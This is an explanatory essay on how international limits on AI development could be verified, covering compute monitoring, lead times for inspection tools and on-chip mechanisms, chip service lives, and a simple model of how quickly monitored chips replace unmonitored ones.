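# Building AI verification and monitoring infrastructure before binding limits are agreed

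## What checking a limit on AI requires, and why it may have to be prepared

A binding limit on artificial intelligence (AI) would be an international legal restriction on developing or deploying AI systems. Some proposals would require developers to test a powerful model for dangerous abilities before releasing it widely, and others would halt work on the most capable systems altogether. Under any such limit, each state that signs will want to know whether the others are complying. Checking this is called verification, and it depends on monitoring, which means collecting the information the checkers need.

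Rival states rarely accept a limit they cannot check, because a state that holds back alone can end up worse off. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, imagine an AI system that would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction unless its developer secured it. A state that takes the precautions while its rival skips them still faces the danger from the rival's system, and has also weakened its own industry. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would prefer that everyone took precautions than that no one did, but each fears being the only one to hold back. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, point out that cooperation can survive when the two sides deal with each other repeatedly, provided that each can detect cheating and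 respond to it.

States have not always insisted on verification before accepting arms control. According to Harack and colleagues, they held back from the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved the problem of verification, which took decades. But they accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. States seem to demand more verification when the stakes are higher, so governments that regard advanced AI as strategically decisive will probably treat it more like chemical weapons than biological ones. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) names the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which included detailed technical procedures for verifying compliance, as perhaps the closest precedent.

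Checking also has to be quick. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two AI powers, one six months behind the other. In its worked example, if the follower ignores the pause from the start, it needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If it starts cheating after both sides have respected the pause for two years, it needs a little under six months, because both countries have kept installing chips and a cheat with more chips moves faster. Gan chose the inputs to illustrate a scenario, not to forecast these times. But the mechanism is plausible, and it means a method of checking that is fast enough at the start of an agreement may be too slow later.

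### Chips, data centres and what runs on them

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor built to do the arithmetic of AI by carrying out huge numbers of simple operations in parallel. A data centre houses these chips, along with their power supply, cooling and network connections. Developers use the chips mainly for training and inference. In training, they pass data through a model and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. In inference, they run the trained model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Compute is the processing power used for either, often measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations) or H100-equivalents.

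The same chips can serve different purposes, so counting them shows how much a state could do with them but not what it is doing. The *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, therefore lists three things a verifier needs to know: where the chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting AI systems can do.

Verification starts from chips because the data and algorithms that AI also depends on are easy to copy and take little space to store. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives five reasons for preferring compute. First, advanced AI requires it, and the compute used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Second, large installations are hard to hide. Third, governments can deny someone chips far more easily than ideas.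 Fourth, inspectors can measure computing capacity in agreed units. Fifth, the chip supply depends on few companies, with TSMC of Taiwan making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Electricity is a less suitable candidate because, as Baker and colleagues note, it has far too many other uses.

Chips are the usual point of control, but an imperfect one. Harack and colleagues warn that the most powerful consumer graphics processors, sold for gaming, are nearly as capable as AI chips. Developers can also rent computing capacity in a country outside the agreement. Some proposals would restrict certain kinds of research as well as hardware, and chip inspections would reveal little about a few people working out a better algorithm. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such a ban, including whistleblowers, automated code reviews and sting operations.

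### Declared and undeclared uses

Most schemes begin with owners of large amounts of compute declaring, in confidence, what they have and what they do with it. Verifiers then have two jobs. They confirm that the declared uses are as described and within the rules, and that no undeclared chips or uses exist. Baker and colleagues adapted this division for AI from a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate.

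Suppose a state declares two data centres, and reports that one serves customers while the other trains a model within the agreed size. It could be cheating in any of these ways:

- The report is false, and the second site trained a different model from the one described.
- The report is accurate but the model breaks the rules anyway, for example because its training data include forbidden biological sequences.
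- Part of the first site trains another model on the side, which nobody reported.
- A third data centre exists that the state never declared, or a large number of chips scattered over many small sites.

A false or rule-breaking report concerns declared uses. To catch it, verifiers need a way to test models, data and code without taking them away, because they are a company's most valuable secrets. The diverted chips and the hidden site are undeclared. An honest state has difficulty proving that it has neither, because opening every building on its list to inspectors does not show that the list is complete.

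Inspectors need both to check declared data centres and to find undeclared ones, because a cheat will choose the route they watch least. Baker and colleagues therefore rate a whole verification system by its weakest part. Perfect knowledge of every declared training run is worth little if a rival can fill an unknown warehouse with chips. At some point, spending more on instruments for known data centres will do less good than spending on finding unknown ones.

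Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem and handle it by comparing sources of information. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes three sources: what a state reports, what inspectors collect on site, and everything else, from news articles to tips from other governments. Analysts compare them roughly once a year, and a false declaration can go unnoticed only if it agrees with the other two sources.

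All this applies to large operations. Baker and colleagues consider only those that run thousands of high-end chips for several months, partly because checking anything smaller would mean intruding on ordinary computers. They concede that small-scale use of a powerful model may also be dangerous.

### The lead-time argument

None of this would call for action before a treaty if governments could order the whole apparatus on the day they signed. The case for an early start rests on the claim that they could not:

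1. Some of the capabilities needed to check a limit take years to build.
2. AI chips sold without those capabilities remain in use for years.
3. Governments may come to want a limit suddenly, and want it working soon.
4. So waiting until they want it can remove the choice of a limit that each side is able to check.

Whether work on verification has to start before governments decide they want a limit depends on two periods. Lead time runs from the decision to build a verification capability until it works at the scale an agreement needs. Warning time runs from when governments decide they want a limit until it must be working. If the lead time is longer than the warning time, work has to start before governments decide they want a limit, by at least the difference between the two. For example, with a lead time of five years and a warning time of two, work has to begin at least three years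 before that decision. If the lead time is shorter than the warning time, nothing is lost by waiting for the decision.

Premise 1 has fair support, mostly from expert judgement. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on computation in data centres cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Some tools already exist. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration in which the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined ran mutually inspected code on private data without exposing the data to one another. He considers the underlying technology good enough for commercial models but would not trust it against a determined great power. For hardware that could satisfy rival states, the UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. Institutions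 also take time to build. Krawec rates compulsory hardware inventories as hardly feasible for now because no international body exists that could demand them.

Premise 2 matters because only new chips will have a new monitoring feature. Harack and colleagues expect that it will take several years after designers add such a feature for chips with it to make up a meaningful share of all AI compute. Every chip sold in the meantime adds to the stock of chips that lack it.

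Past crises provide evidence that a sudden change of mind is possible. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which even rivals cooperated deeply and fairly quickly. They suggest that an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near miss could have a similar effect. These two cases don't show how often a crisis passes without leading to cooperation. Premise 3 requires only that such a change be possible, but its likelihood affects how much to spend on preparation.

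A government that had not prepared would still have options. Interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers need little preparation, and Baker and colleagues think they could provide some assurance, though how much is unclear. The government could also use cruder measures, such as barring chip exports to whole countries because nobody can check what the buyers do with the chips. But it might lack a limit precise enough to leave harmless uses alone and reliable enough for a rival to stake its security on.

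### Where the objections bite

The most direct reply concerns premise 2. Owners may be able to retrofit their chips by adding monitoring to hardware already installed. Harack and colleagues think that devices placed outside the chip, for instance in network equipment, might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and deploy. If so, chips sold in the meantime could still be verified. But they also say that the difficulty, cost and time of doing this at scale remain unknown, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that retrofitted meters for power and data traffic cannot confirm what a chip is computing. Someone would also still have to develop the devices and get a rival to accept them, which is work that premise 1 covers, so retrofitting weakens the argument considerably but does not refute it.

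Others object that the technology will change, so equipment built now will not fit the rule that governments eventually want. This objection does not dispute the premises about delay, but it questions an assumption behind premise 1, that anyone can tell today which capabilities a future limit will need. It has some merit. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) observe in *How to Catch a GPU* that the compute required for dangerous capabilities may fall over time, which would let more actors violate a limit. A system designed to monitor a few giant sites would then miss much of the relevant activity. Baker and colleagues conclude that no fixed threshold can hold indefinitely, and that verification should follow the frontier of AI capability while societies prepare their defences. The objection applies much more to highly specialised equipment than to trained people or general inspection methods.

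Someone can accept every premise and still oppose building the tools because they think the tools will be abused. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verification can expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. Such an opponent rejects the step from point 4 to action, since losing the option of a checkable limit may be less harmful than the abuse, and estimates of lead times can't settle that disagreement.

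Starting early keeps the option of a binding limit open only if the other side believes the results, and it may suspect a hidden back door in any device it did not make. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. Simpler devices, which older factories could make under joint supervision, may be easier to trust. If distrust is a serious obstacle, a state that spends years perfecting a tool alone may end up with one its rival refuses to install, which is a reason to involve the rival early.

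### The Collingridge dilemma

This timing problem predates AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to control when its effects are least known. Early on, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it, and by the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). One reason is that companies, investors and users by then depend on the technology and will defend it.

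Experience shows that attempts to control technology can succeed, which the dilemma, taken strictly, would rule out. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, cites civil aviation and nuclear power, the latter of which Collingridge himself regarded as the worst case. Regulators managed both fairly well, partly because the risk was concentrated in a limited number of facilities with competent operators. Risks from diffuse and weakly defined capabilities have proved harder to manage. AI seems to belong partly to each group, because its capabilities are about as diffuse as a technology's can be, but the largest data centres are few and conspicuous.

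Collingridge advised societies to keep their options open and prefer decisions they can later correct, rather than regulate early and hope for the best. Genus and Stirling stress this advice, which has been neglected. Preparing verification can be a correctable decision, because nobody has to know yet which rule, if any, will be needed.

A government that is undecided about a limit on AI, or opposed to one, can still prepare to check it by funding inspection methods or research on secure hardware. Much of this work is also common to many rules. Baker and colleagues observe that whether an agreement demands safety tests, disclosure or a halt, verifiers must first establish which models, data and code the developers used.

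Preparing to check a limit is not entirely separate from adopting one. Hardware that refuses to run forbidden work enforces a rule as well as checking it, so whoever installs it has partly adopted the rule. Preparation also changes what governments can agree on. According to Harack and colleagues, new ways of verifying missiles near the end of the Cold War widened the range of realistic deals and eventually made possible the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces. People who oppose any limit on AI therefore have a reason to oppose the preparations too, and supporters of preparation cannot honestly call it politically neutral.

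## Deciding what must be started before an agreement exists

Governments do not have to start work now on everything a future limit would need. They can sort the candidates in four steps:

1. List what inspectors would have to establish, and the capabilities that would let them do it.
2. Estimate the lead time of each capability.
3. Separate out the serial time, the part that more money or staff cannot shorten because one step must follow another.
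4. Compare the result with a range of plausible warning times.

A capability is at risk if its lead time exceeds the warning time. Lead times are usually estimated as ranges, so many capabilities will be at risk only if the work goes slowly. A modest head start may be enough for these.

The list in step 1 should begin with tasks, such as confirming declared uses and finding undeclared ones, because different tools can often do the same job. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to gather the evidence, ranging from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes, and think that any of the six, fully developed, could verify compliance alone. A missing tool therefore doesn't always rule out a limit. The tools needed also depend on the rule. Inspectors could check that a data centre is shut by visiting it, but to check a cap on the size of training runs they would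 need to know what its chips had been computing.

Step 3 shows whether a crash programme could make up for a late start. Testers can't attack a prototype before engineers have built it, and a factory can't mass-produce a device while engineers are still redesigning it in response to those attacks. Money can pay for competing designs or a second production line, but these stages must still happen in order. If a three-year project includes two years of work that must be done in sequence, a government that starts eighteen months before it needs the device will be at least six months late, whatever it spends.

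There is a reason to start work early if delay would destroy information, even if the work is short. A government could set up a register of AI chips fairly quickly, so judged by lead time alone, the register could wait. But chips change hands, and if the register opened late, officials would have to trace sales that nobody recorded.

### Published lead times

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report for MIRI, identifies mechanisms that need substantial work before anyone can use them. The table lists these alongside methods that could start sooner. The first entry comes from MIRI's 2026 summary of the report, and the rest come from the report.

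| Capability | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres, with cameras | Almost none |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Under 1 year |
| Register of chip owners and locations | Under 1 year |
| Sensors that record chips' power use or network traffic | 1 to 3 years |
| Secure processor and tamper-proof enclosure added to existing chips | 1 to 3 years |
| Locating chips by how fast they answer trusted servers | 2 to 4 years |
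| New chips with stronger security | 2 to 5 years, including their spread through the installed stock |
| Inference-only chips | At least 2 years, plus time for mass production |
| Mutually trusted data centre | No figure; possibly years of joint work |
| Protection of model weights against the most capable states | No figure; possibly many years |

An inference-only chip would run trained models but be impractical for training new ones, so its owner could keep using it under a ban on large training runs. In a mutually trusted data centre, where both sides have checked the hardware and software, both sides could rerun samples of each other's work without exposing secrets.

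Scher and Thiergart based these lead times on published research and conversations with experts, and they describe them as quick, preliminary estimates, with low confidence in most of them. They also assumed political will similar to that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they call their assumptions very optimistic. Under those conditions, most of the time goes to technical research and development. Extra money would probably not shorten the lead times much, since the estimates already assume that governments are making an exceptional effort. But a small programme in the years before a crisis would move more slowly, so a year of preparation may save less than a year later unless it goes into steps that must be done in sequence.

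Estimates of how long it would take to add a secure processor to existing chips are particularly uncertain. Scher and Thiergart give one to three years in their appendix on early work, two to five years in their main list of mechanisms, and under two years to design and test one particular version. Harack and colleagues hope for devices outside the chip within several months, but they may mean something simpler, such as a device that records network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a schematic design for such a device, but someone would still have to build it, test it against attack and install it in working data centres.

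In its 2026 summary, MIRI did not revise the lead times. It noted a growing market for chips specialised for inference, such as those from the American company Groq, but warned that a determined state might still be able to train models on them. The inference-only chips that an agreement would need therefore still have to be developed separately. Lead times run from the start of the work, so the nearly two years since Scher and Thiergart made their estimates have not by themselves shortened the wait.

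### What "a few years" implies

Harack and colleagues judge that a serious effort could make data-centre rules verifiable "within a few years". A government acting in a crisis may not have that long, which supports starting early.

The estimate is also a reason for some patience. If a serious effort would succeed that quickly, a government that expects a long warning can wait and learn more about which rule it wants. Harack and colleagues also allow for difficult conditions in their estimate. They assume that developers can spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that an agreement may have to cover secret military and intelligence work. Preparing for a narrower agreement, limited to large commercial data centres, might take less time.

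How much this weakens the case for urgency depends on whether anyone works to develop verification technology. Harack and colleagues expect AI computation to remain largely unverifiable without political will, so a government that waits for the technology to mature on its own may find it no closer to ready.

Some rules may not be verifiable even with a long warning. Harack and colleagues expect that, even after five years of serious work, a system for detecting and responding to computational emergencies would only "maybe" be verifiable, and limits on AI-enabled weapons would be verifiable only to a limited degree. Comparing lead time with warning time will not settle such cases, so a government has to decide whether the research is worth funding at all.

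Checks on chip exports, a less demanding purpose, could be ready sooner. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine ways to confirm where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They consider all of these methods feasible in about a year, and American officials, exporters or accredited auditors could carry out the checks under existing export rules. They also think the methods could help to monitor future AI agreements. But an exporting country can make checks a condition of sale, whereas a rival state would have to accept them voluntarily and might put far more resources into defeating them. The one-year estimate therefore probably doesn't apply to a treaty between great powers, though experience with exports could shorten the work of preparing to verify one.

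### The chip-making window

There may be another deadline besides warning time. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) argues that new on-chip mechanisms also have to be introduced while only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips. In 2023, TSMC's only competitors at the leading edge were Samsung and Intel. Governments with influence over these companies could require a monitoring feature in most new AI chips. If production spreads, buyers who object to the feature can buy from other manufacturers.

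Ansari allows 18 months to four years to develop the mechanisms and another four years for them to become sufficiently widespread, which makes five and a half to eight years. Both figures come from a 2024 report by Aarne and colleagues, published by CNAS, an American security think tank. Ansari compares this timeline with two possible dates for the end of the present concentration, about 2032 on a pessimistic view and about 2036 on an optimistic one.

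A project that began at the end of 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. It would probably miss the pessimistic date but meet the optimistic one with at least a year to spare. On the slower estimate, governments would have to begin by 2028 to finish by 2036. The end dates are less certain than this arithmetic suggests, because Ansari presents them as scenarios and relied on published literature, without a formal survey of experts. The estimates in this field also don't come from many independent groups, since Aarne and Scher both also worked on the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues.

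China's domestic chips are the obvious test of the argument. Ansari cites sharply different assessments of them. In one, Chinese manufacturing is generations behind in key areas, such as the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest features on a chip. In another, Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs, and in a third, self-sufficiency is years or even decades away. These may be compatible, because a country can produce some good chips long before it can make all it needs. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls speed up the rival's own chip industry. If that is right, governments that use their control of the supply chain too aggressively could lose it sooner.

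The opportunity to control China's chips through Western suppliers is already partly gone, because a rule imposed on those suppliers would not reach chips that China designs and makes itself. Harack and colleagues say that a new on-chip mechanism might require the active participation of Huawei as well as Nvidia. But an agreement between the United States and China would depend much less on leverage over suppliers, because each government could order its own companies to install the mechanism. The concentration of chip production matters more for covering countries that stay outside the agreement. It also helps inspectors look for secret chip production, since they have fewer factories to watch.

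Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* that concentration also makes hardware integrity harder to verify. That is bound to make a rival more suspicious of hidden back doors. For an agreement between great powers, the window is therefore a weaker reason for haste than Ansari suggests.

### Three warning times

Nobody knows how much warning governments will have. In July 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus showed August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI system and October 2032 for the first general one. The median expert surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) put artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, and governments that decide late could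 still have little warning, even if progress is slow. This section therefore works through several cases, assuming that nobody has prepared.

With six months of warning, governments would have physical inspections, cameras, interviews and whatever their intelligence agencies could find. A chip register, with a lead time of "under a year", might not be ready in time. Devices outside the chip would be ready only if the most optimistic estimate proved right. Inspectors could confirm that declared chips had stayed in place, or that particular data centres were switched off, but they would struggle to show what a running chip was computing unless they could see the code.

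A very short warning favours quick, intrusive methods. Scher and Thiergart stress that greater access can often make up for missing technology, but they suggest that inspectors who see sensitive code might have to live on site, with limits on their contact with home. A government strongly opposed to admitting such inspectors has a reason to develop less intrusive tools early. Scher and Thiergart, like Harack and colleagues, also recommend keeping AI data centres off sensitive military sites, where inspections would be much harder to accept.

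An agreement that starts with crude methods could last long enough for engineers to finish better ones. In Gan's illustrative example, a voluntary pause remains sustainable for about 19 months if the cost of monitoring stays constant. By then, a cheating follower could catch up in under seven months, and monitoring strict enough to deter it would cost more than the participants would accept. Together with six months of warning, this would give engineers about 25 months, enough on the faster estimates to equip existing chips with better tools.

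With two years of warning, a chip register would be ready. Inspectors given temporary access to code could probably also learn how permitted work looks from outside, in its power use and network traffic, and then watch for departures from that pattern. Scher and Thiergart think this would take less than two years. Sensors and secure processors for existing chips might be ready or might be a year late. New secure chips would be ready only on the fastest estimate. Inference-only chips would almost certainly not be ready, because they need two years of development plus time for mass production.

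Early work on devices for existing chips helps most in this case. If these devices take one to three years, a head start equivalent to one year of full effort would remove the risk, whereas new secure chips would need a head start of up to three years. A government with a small budget should therefore start with the devices, particularly with building prototypes and testing them against attacks, which must happen before manufacture.

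With six years of warning, every capability for which Scher and Thiergart give a complete lead time would be ready, including new secure chips. Inference-only chips might also be ready, but the time needed to mass-produce them is unknown. A mutually trusted data centre seems achievable, but protecting model weights against the strongest states might take more than six years.

The figures Ansari takes from Aarne and colleagues are less reassuring. On the slower estimate, new on-chip mechanisms would arrive two years late. The difference may be partly because Scher and Thiergart assume exceptional political will. On Aarne and colleagues' figures, at least half of the total lead time comes after the design is finished, while the new chips spread. A larger research budget would do little to shorten that wait.

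## Calculating how long unmonitored chips stay in use

How much it matters that older chips lack a monitoring feature depends on how long they keep running and how quickly new ones outnumber them. People disagree sharply about how long chips last, partly because they mean different things by it. A chip has at least four lifetimes:

- Its physical life ends when it breaks beyond repair.
- Its economic life ends when running it costs more than it earns.
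- Its accounting life is the number of years over which its owner spreads the purchase price in the company's accounts.
- Its service life ends when the last person to use it switches it off for good.

Verification depends on service life, because a chip that still runs can be used to break a rule, whatever its book value. The other lifetimes help estimate service life. Economic life suggests when an ordinary business will stop using a chip, and physical life sets an upper limit. Physical life is particularly relevant to cheating, since a state training a secret model may run chips that no business would pay to keep.

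### How often chips break

One of the longest records comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States that ran for nearly seven years. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) studies its 18,688 graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI) over more than 100,000 GPU-years, and finds that reliability depended on how well the chips shed heat. Titan's operators had to carry out three rounds of repairs on the GPUs and their mountings. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, looks at the best-cooled section of the machine, where over 95% of the GPUs survived three years. After six years, more than 90% of those in the best positions were still working, and more than 60% of those in the worst.

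Summit, which replaced Titan, ran more than 27,000 Nvidia V100 chips from 2018 to 2024. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Oak Ridge kept them over 80% busy for five and a half years, and that only 0.4% ever had a double-bit error, a memory fault that the chip can detect but not correct. The total failure rate must have been higher, because this figure covers only one kind of fault. But Goedecke found no sign that the laboratory had to buy a second set of GPUs, and such a purchase would have been hard to miss.

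Newer chips draw more power and may wear out faster. The most quoted evidence comes from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s and recorded 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of these, and faults in GPU memory caused another 72. At that rate, there would be about nine such events per hundred chips in a year, which some people cite as a 9% failure rate. Zeoli points out that Meta was counting interruptions to training, and that a restart fixes most memory errors.

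Replacements are a better measure. Zeoli cites records from Delta, an American research cluster. Its operators replaced six GPUs among 448 A100s observed for 895 days and 608 H100s observed for 146 days. The annual replacement rate was 0.36% for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s. If the H100 rate held for six years, only about 5% would fail. However, that rate is based on about two replacements in less than five months, which is too little data to show how often the chips will fail after years of use.

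The evidence for a much shorter life is weaker. Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts useful life at one to three years because of wear and rapid obsolescence. On wear, it relies on an unnamed Google architect, who said that heavily used GPUs last one to two years and three at most. Goedecke traced the quotation to a social media post by an anonymous investor, who seems to have taken it from a paid interview with an industry insider. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* repeats the quotation, but also reports that Amin Vahdat, who runs AI infrastructure technology at Google, says the company has seven- and eight-year-old TPUs (its own AI chips) running at full utilisation. Vahdat didn't say how many of the original chips had survived, but he was speaking on the record about his own company's hardware, and the supercomputer data also suggest a longer life.

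### The dispute over depreciation

Companies expense the cost of a server over several years, which accountants call depreciation. Using a longer period makes each year's expense smaller and the reported profit larger. According to theCUBE Research, a technology analysis firm, Amazon lengthened this period from three years in 2017 to six in 2024, while Alphabet and Microsoft went from four to six.

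These figures reflect judgement as well as evidence. In January 2025 Meta lengthened the accounting life of most of its servers and network equipment to five and a half years. Feeley (2026), in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*, reports that this change cut Meta's depreciation for the year by $2.92 billion. In the same month, according to the Compute Law Blog, Amazon shortened its figure from six years to five because AI equipment does not last as long, although theCUBE Research still lists six for 2025. Both companies have detailed records of their own equipment, yet they moved in opposite directions. Their schedules cover servers and network equipment in general, so, as IntuitionLabs notes, they are not estimates of how long an individual GPU will work.

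Michael Burry, the investor known from *The Big Short*, thinks the big technology companies overestimate the useful life of their chips. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) reports Burry's estimate that the largest of these companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Burry points to a product cycle of two to three years, but that is how often better chips appear, and owners can keep using the old ones.

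Burry could be right about the accounting even if the chips run for eight years. Zeoli estimates that an H100 bought for $40,000 in late 2023 would earn about half of its six-year cash return in the first two years, which suggests that equal yearly depreciation charges understate the early loss of value. Rajgopal notes that old chips can still work even if the accounting is wrong. The dispute matters much less for verification than its prominence suggests, because a chip that has lost most of its resale value can do as much forbidden training as when it was new.

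### When owners stop using them

Owners tend to keep a chip while it earns more than it costs to run. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, began renting out A100s in 2020 at $4.10 an hour. Zeoli puts the price six years later at $1.02 to $1.58, and the running cost at about $0.40. Such margins give the cloud company CoreWeave reason to keep its A100s, which it reportedly plans to rent out through 2029. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100 Could Remain in Active AI Use Through 2029* notes that this would give the A100 about nine years of commercial service.

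Shortages make old chips more attractive. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. In October 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier, and that Meta would probably keep using its GPUs after writing off their full cost. According to the Russian news report *Nvidia* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, now claims that its chips last eight years or more, but he has an obvious interest in persuading buyers of this.

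A shortage of electricity has the opposite effect. Goedecke gives the example of the B100, a newer chip that supposedly draws twice as much power as an A100 and does five times as much work. An owner that cannot get more power may therefore replace chips that still work. Goedecke says Titan closed for a similar reason. It could have kept running, but Oak Ridge preferred to spend its money and maintenance effort on newer hardware.

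Actual retirements suggest a service life well above three years. Zeoli reports that Google Cloud withdrew its last P100s nine years after the chip's launch, Microsoft Azure withdrew the V100 after eight, and both withdrew the older K80 after about seven. Many of those chips will have been younger, since the companies did not buy them all at launch. But a chip withdrawn from rental may stay in use elsewhere.

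In February 2026 the head of AWS, Matt Garman, said that his company had never retired an A100 server. WhiteFiber, which sells GPU computing, attributes this to demand outstripping supply. The oldest of those servers had been running for little more than five years, so the statement gives only a minimum for how long some of them will stay in use. Goedecke also suggests some caution, because AWS might have a stock of unused A100s to swap in for broken ones.

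Six years seems a reasonable central assumption for service life, with three as a low case and nine as a high one. Service life would be as short as three years only if owners abandoned many working chips, which could happen if electricity became scarce enough. It would be as long as nine only if computing power were scarce for a long time or owners cared little about cost.

### How fast the stock grows

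Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, reports in *AI chips* that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023 (finding dated 29 October 2026). At the current rate, quarterly sales double every nine months. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

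The total is less certain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. It has risen since, because Google's TPUs alone added about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says most of its estimates for particular chips could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. It counts chips when they are delivered, which may be some time before anyone switches them on, and it does not subtract retired chips. Including retired chips probably makes little difference, since most of the world's AI compute is less than two years old.

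### A model of turnover

Suppose that from year 0 every new AI chip has a monitoring mechanism, and that no older chip does. The calculation below shows what share of the compute in use would have the mechanism after *t* years. It is an original illustration, not a published forecast.

Let sales grow at a continuous rate *r*, and let every chip run for exactly *L* years. If owners buy compute at a rate *S* in year 0, they buy it at a rate *S*e^(*rt*) after *t* years. The compute in use at that point is everything sold in the previous *L* years, which adds up to:

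(*S*/*r*) × (e^(*rt*) − e^(*r*(*t* − *L*)))

The equipped part is everything sold since year 0:

(*S*/*r*) × (e^(*rt*) − 1)

Dividing the equipped part by the total gives the equipped share:

**(1 − e^(−*rt*)) / (1 − e^(−*rL*))**

This formula holds until *t* reaches *L*, when the last old chip retires and the share becomes 100%. The size of the market, *S*, cancels out. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, *r* is ln 2.5, or about 0.916, and e^(−*rt*) equals 2.5^(−*t*). With a six-year service life, the top of the fraction after one year is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the bottom is 0.996, so the equipped share is 60%. It reaches 84% after two years and 90% after about two and a half.

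Zeoli calculates that when the number of installed chips grows by 50% a year, 61% of them are two years old or younger. As a check, the formula gives the same result for 50% growth and a six-year life.

The share rises quickly because new chips swamp the old ones, and hardly at all because the old ones disappear. The fraction of the original unequipped compute still running after *t* years is:

**(1 − e^(−*r*(*L* − *t*))) / (1 − e^(−*rL*))**

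If chips last six years, about 98% of the compute in use in year 0 is still in use two years later. Only chips that were more than four years old in year 0 have retired by then, and they account for about 2% of the year-0 compute because sales were much smaller when owners bought them.

Each year of delay in introducing the mechanism multiplies the amount of compute without it by 2.5. If 15 million H100-equivalents lacked the mechanism today, about 38 million would lack it after a one-year delay and 94 million after two. Most of that compute would then stay in use for years, unless owners could retrofit it. The mechanism covers 84% of compute two years after it arrives, however late that is, so a government that looks only at the share could wrongly conclude that waiting does no harm.

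### If a limit stops sales from growing

An agreement might also restrict chip production. Suppose that sales stop growing in year 0 and stay at that level. The equipped compute after *t* years is then *St*, and the old chips retire on the same schedule as before. With a six-year life, the equipped share is 48% after one year and 65% after two, and reaches 90% after about 5.2 years. The table compares these results with those for shorter and longer lives.

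| Service life | Sales after year 0 | Equipped after 1 year | Equipped after 2 years | Time to reach 90% | Old compute still running after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Growing 2.5-fold a year | 64% | 90% | 2.0 years | 64% |
| 6 years | Growing 2.5-fold a year | 60% | 84% | 2.5 years | 98% |
| 9 years | Growing 2.5-fold a year | 60% | 84% | 2.5 years | Over 99% |
| 3 years | Flat | 52% | 75% | 2.7 years | 64% |
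| 6 years | Flat | 48% | 65% | 5.2 years | 98% |
| 9 years | Flat | 48% | 65% | 7.4 years | Over 99% |

Whether chips last three years or nine changes the time it takes for the share of chips equipped for monitoring to reach 90% by only about half a year while sales are growing, but by nearly five years once sales are flat. A government that expects to restrict chip production therefore has much more reason to find out how long chips last.

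It also has a reason to install the mechanism before the restriction begins. If new chips carried the mechanism for the two years before the restriction, 84% of chips in use would have it on the day the restriction began and 95% would have it two years later. If the mechanism and the restriction began together, the share after two years would be 65%. These figures assume that chips last six years and that sales grow until the restriction begins, then level off.

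Restricting production may also keep old chips in use longer. If AWS keeps its A100s because it can't get enough computing power, a limit that makes new chips scarcer gives every owner the same reason to keep old ones. Service life could then rise from six years towards nine. Unmonitored chips might also become especially valuable to anyone who wants to avoid the rules. The estimates that assume flat sales and a six-year service life may therefore be optimistic.

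### What the model leaves out

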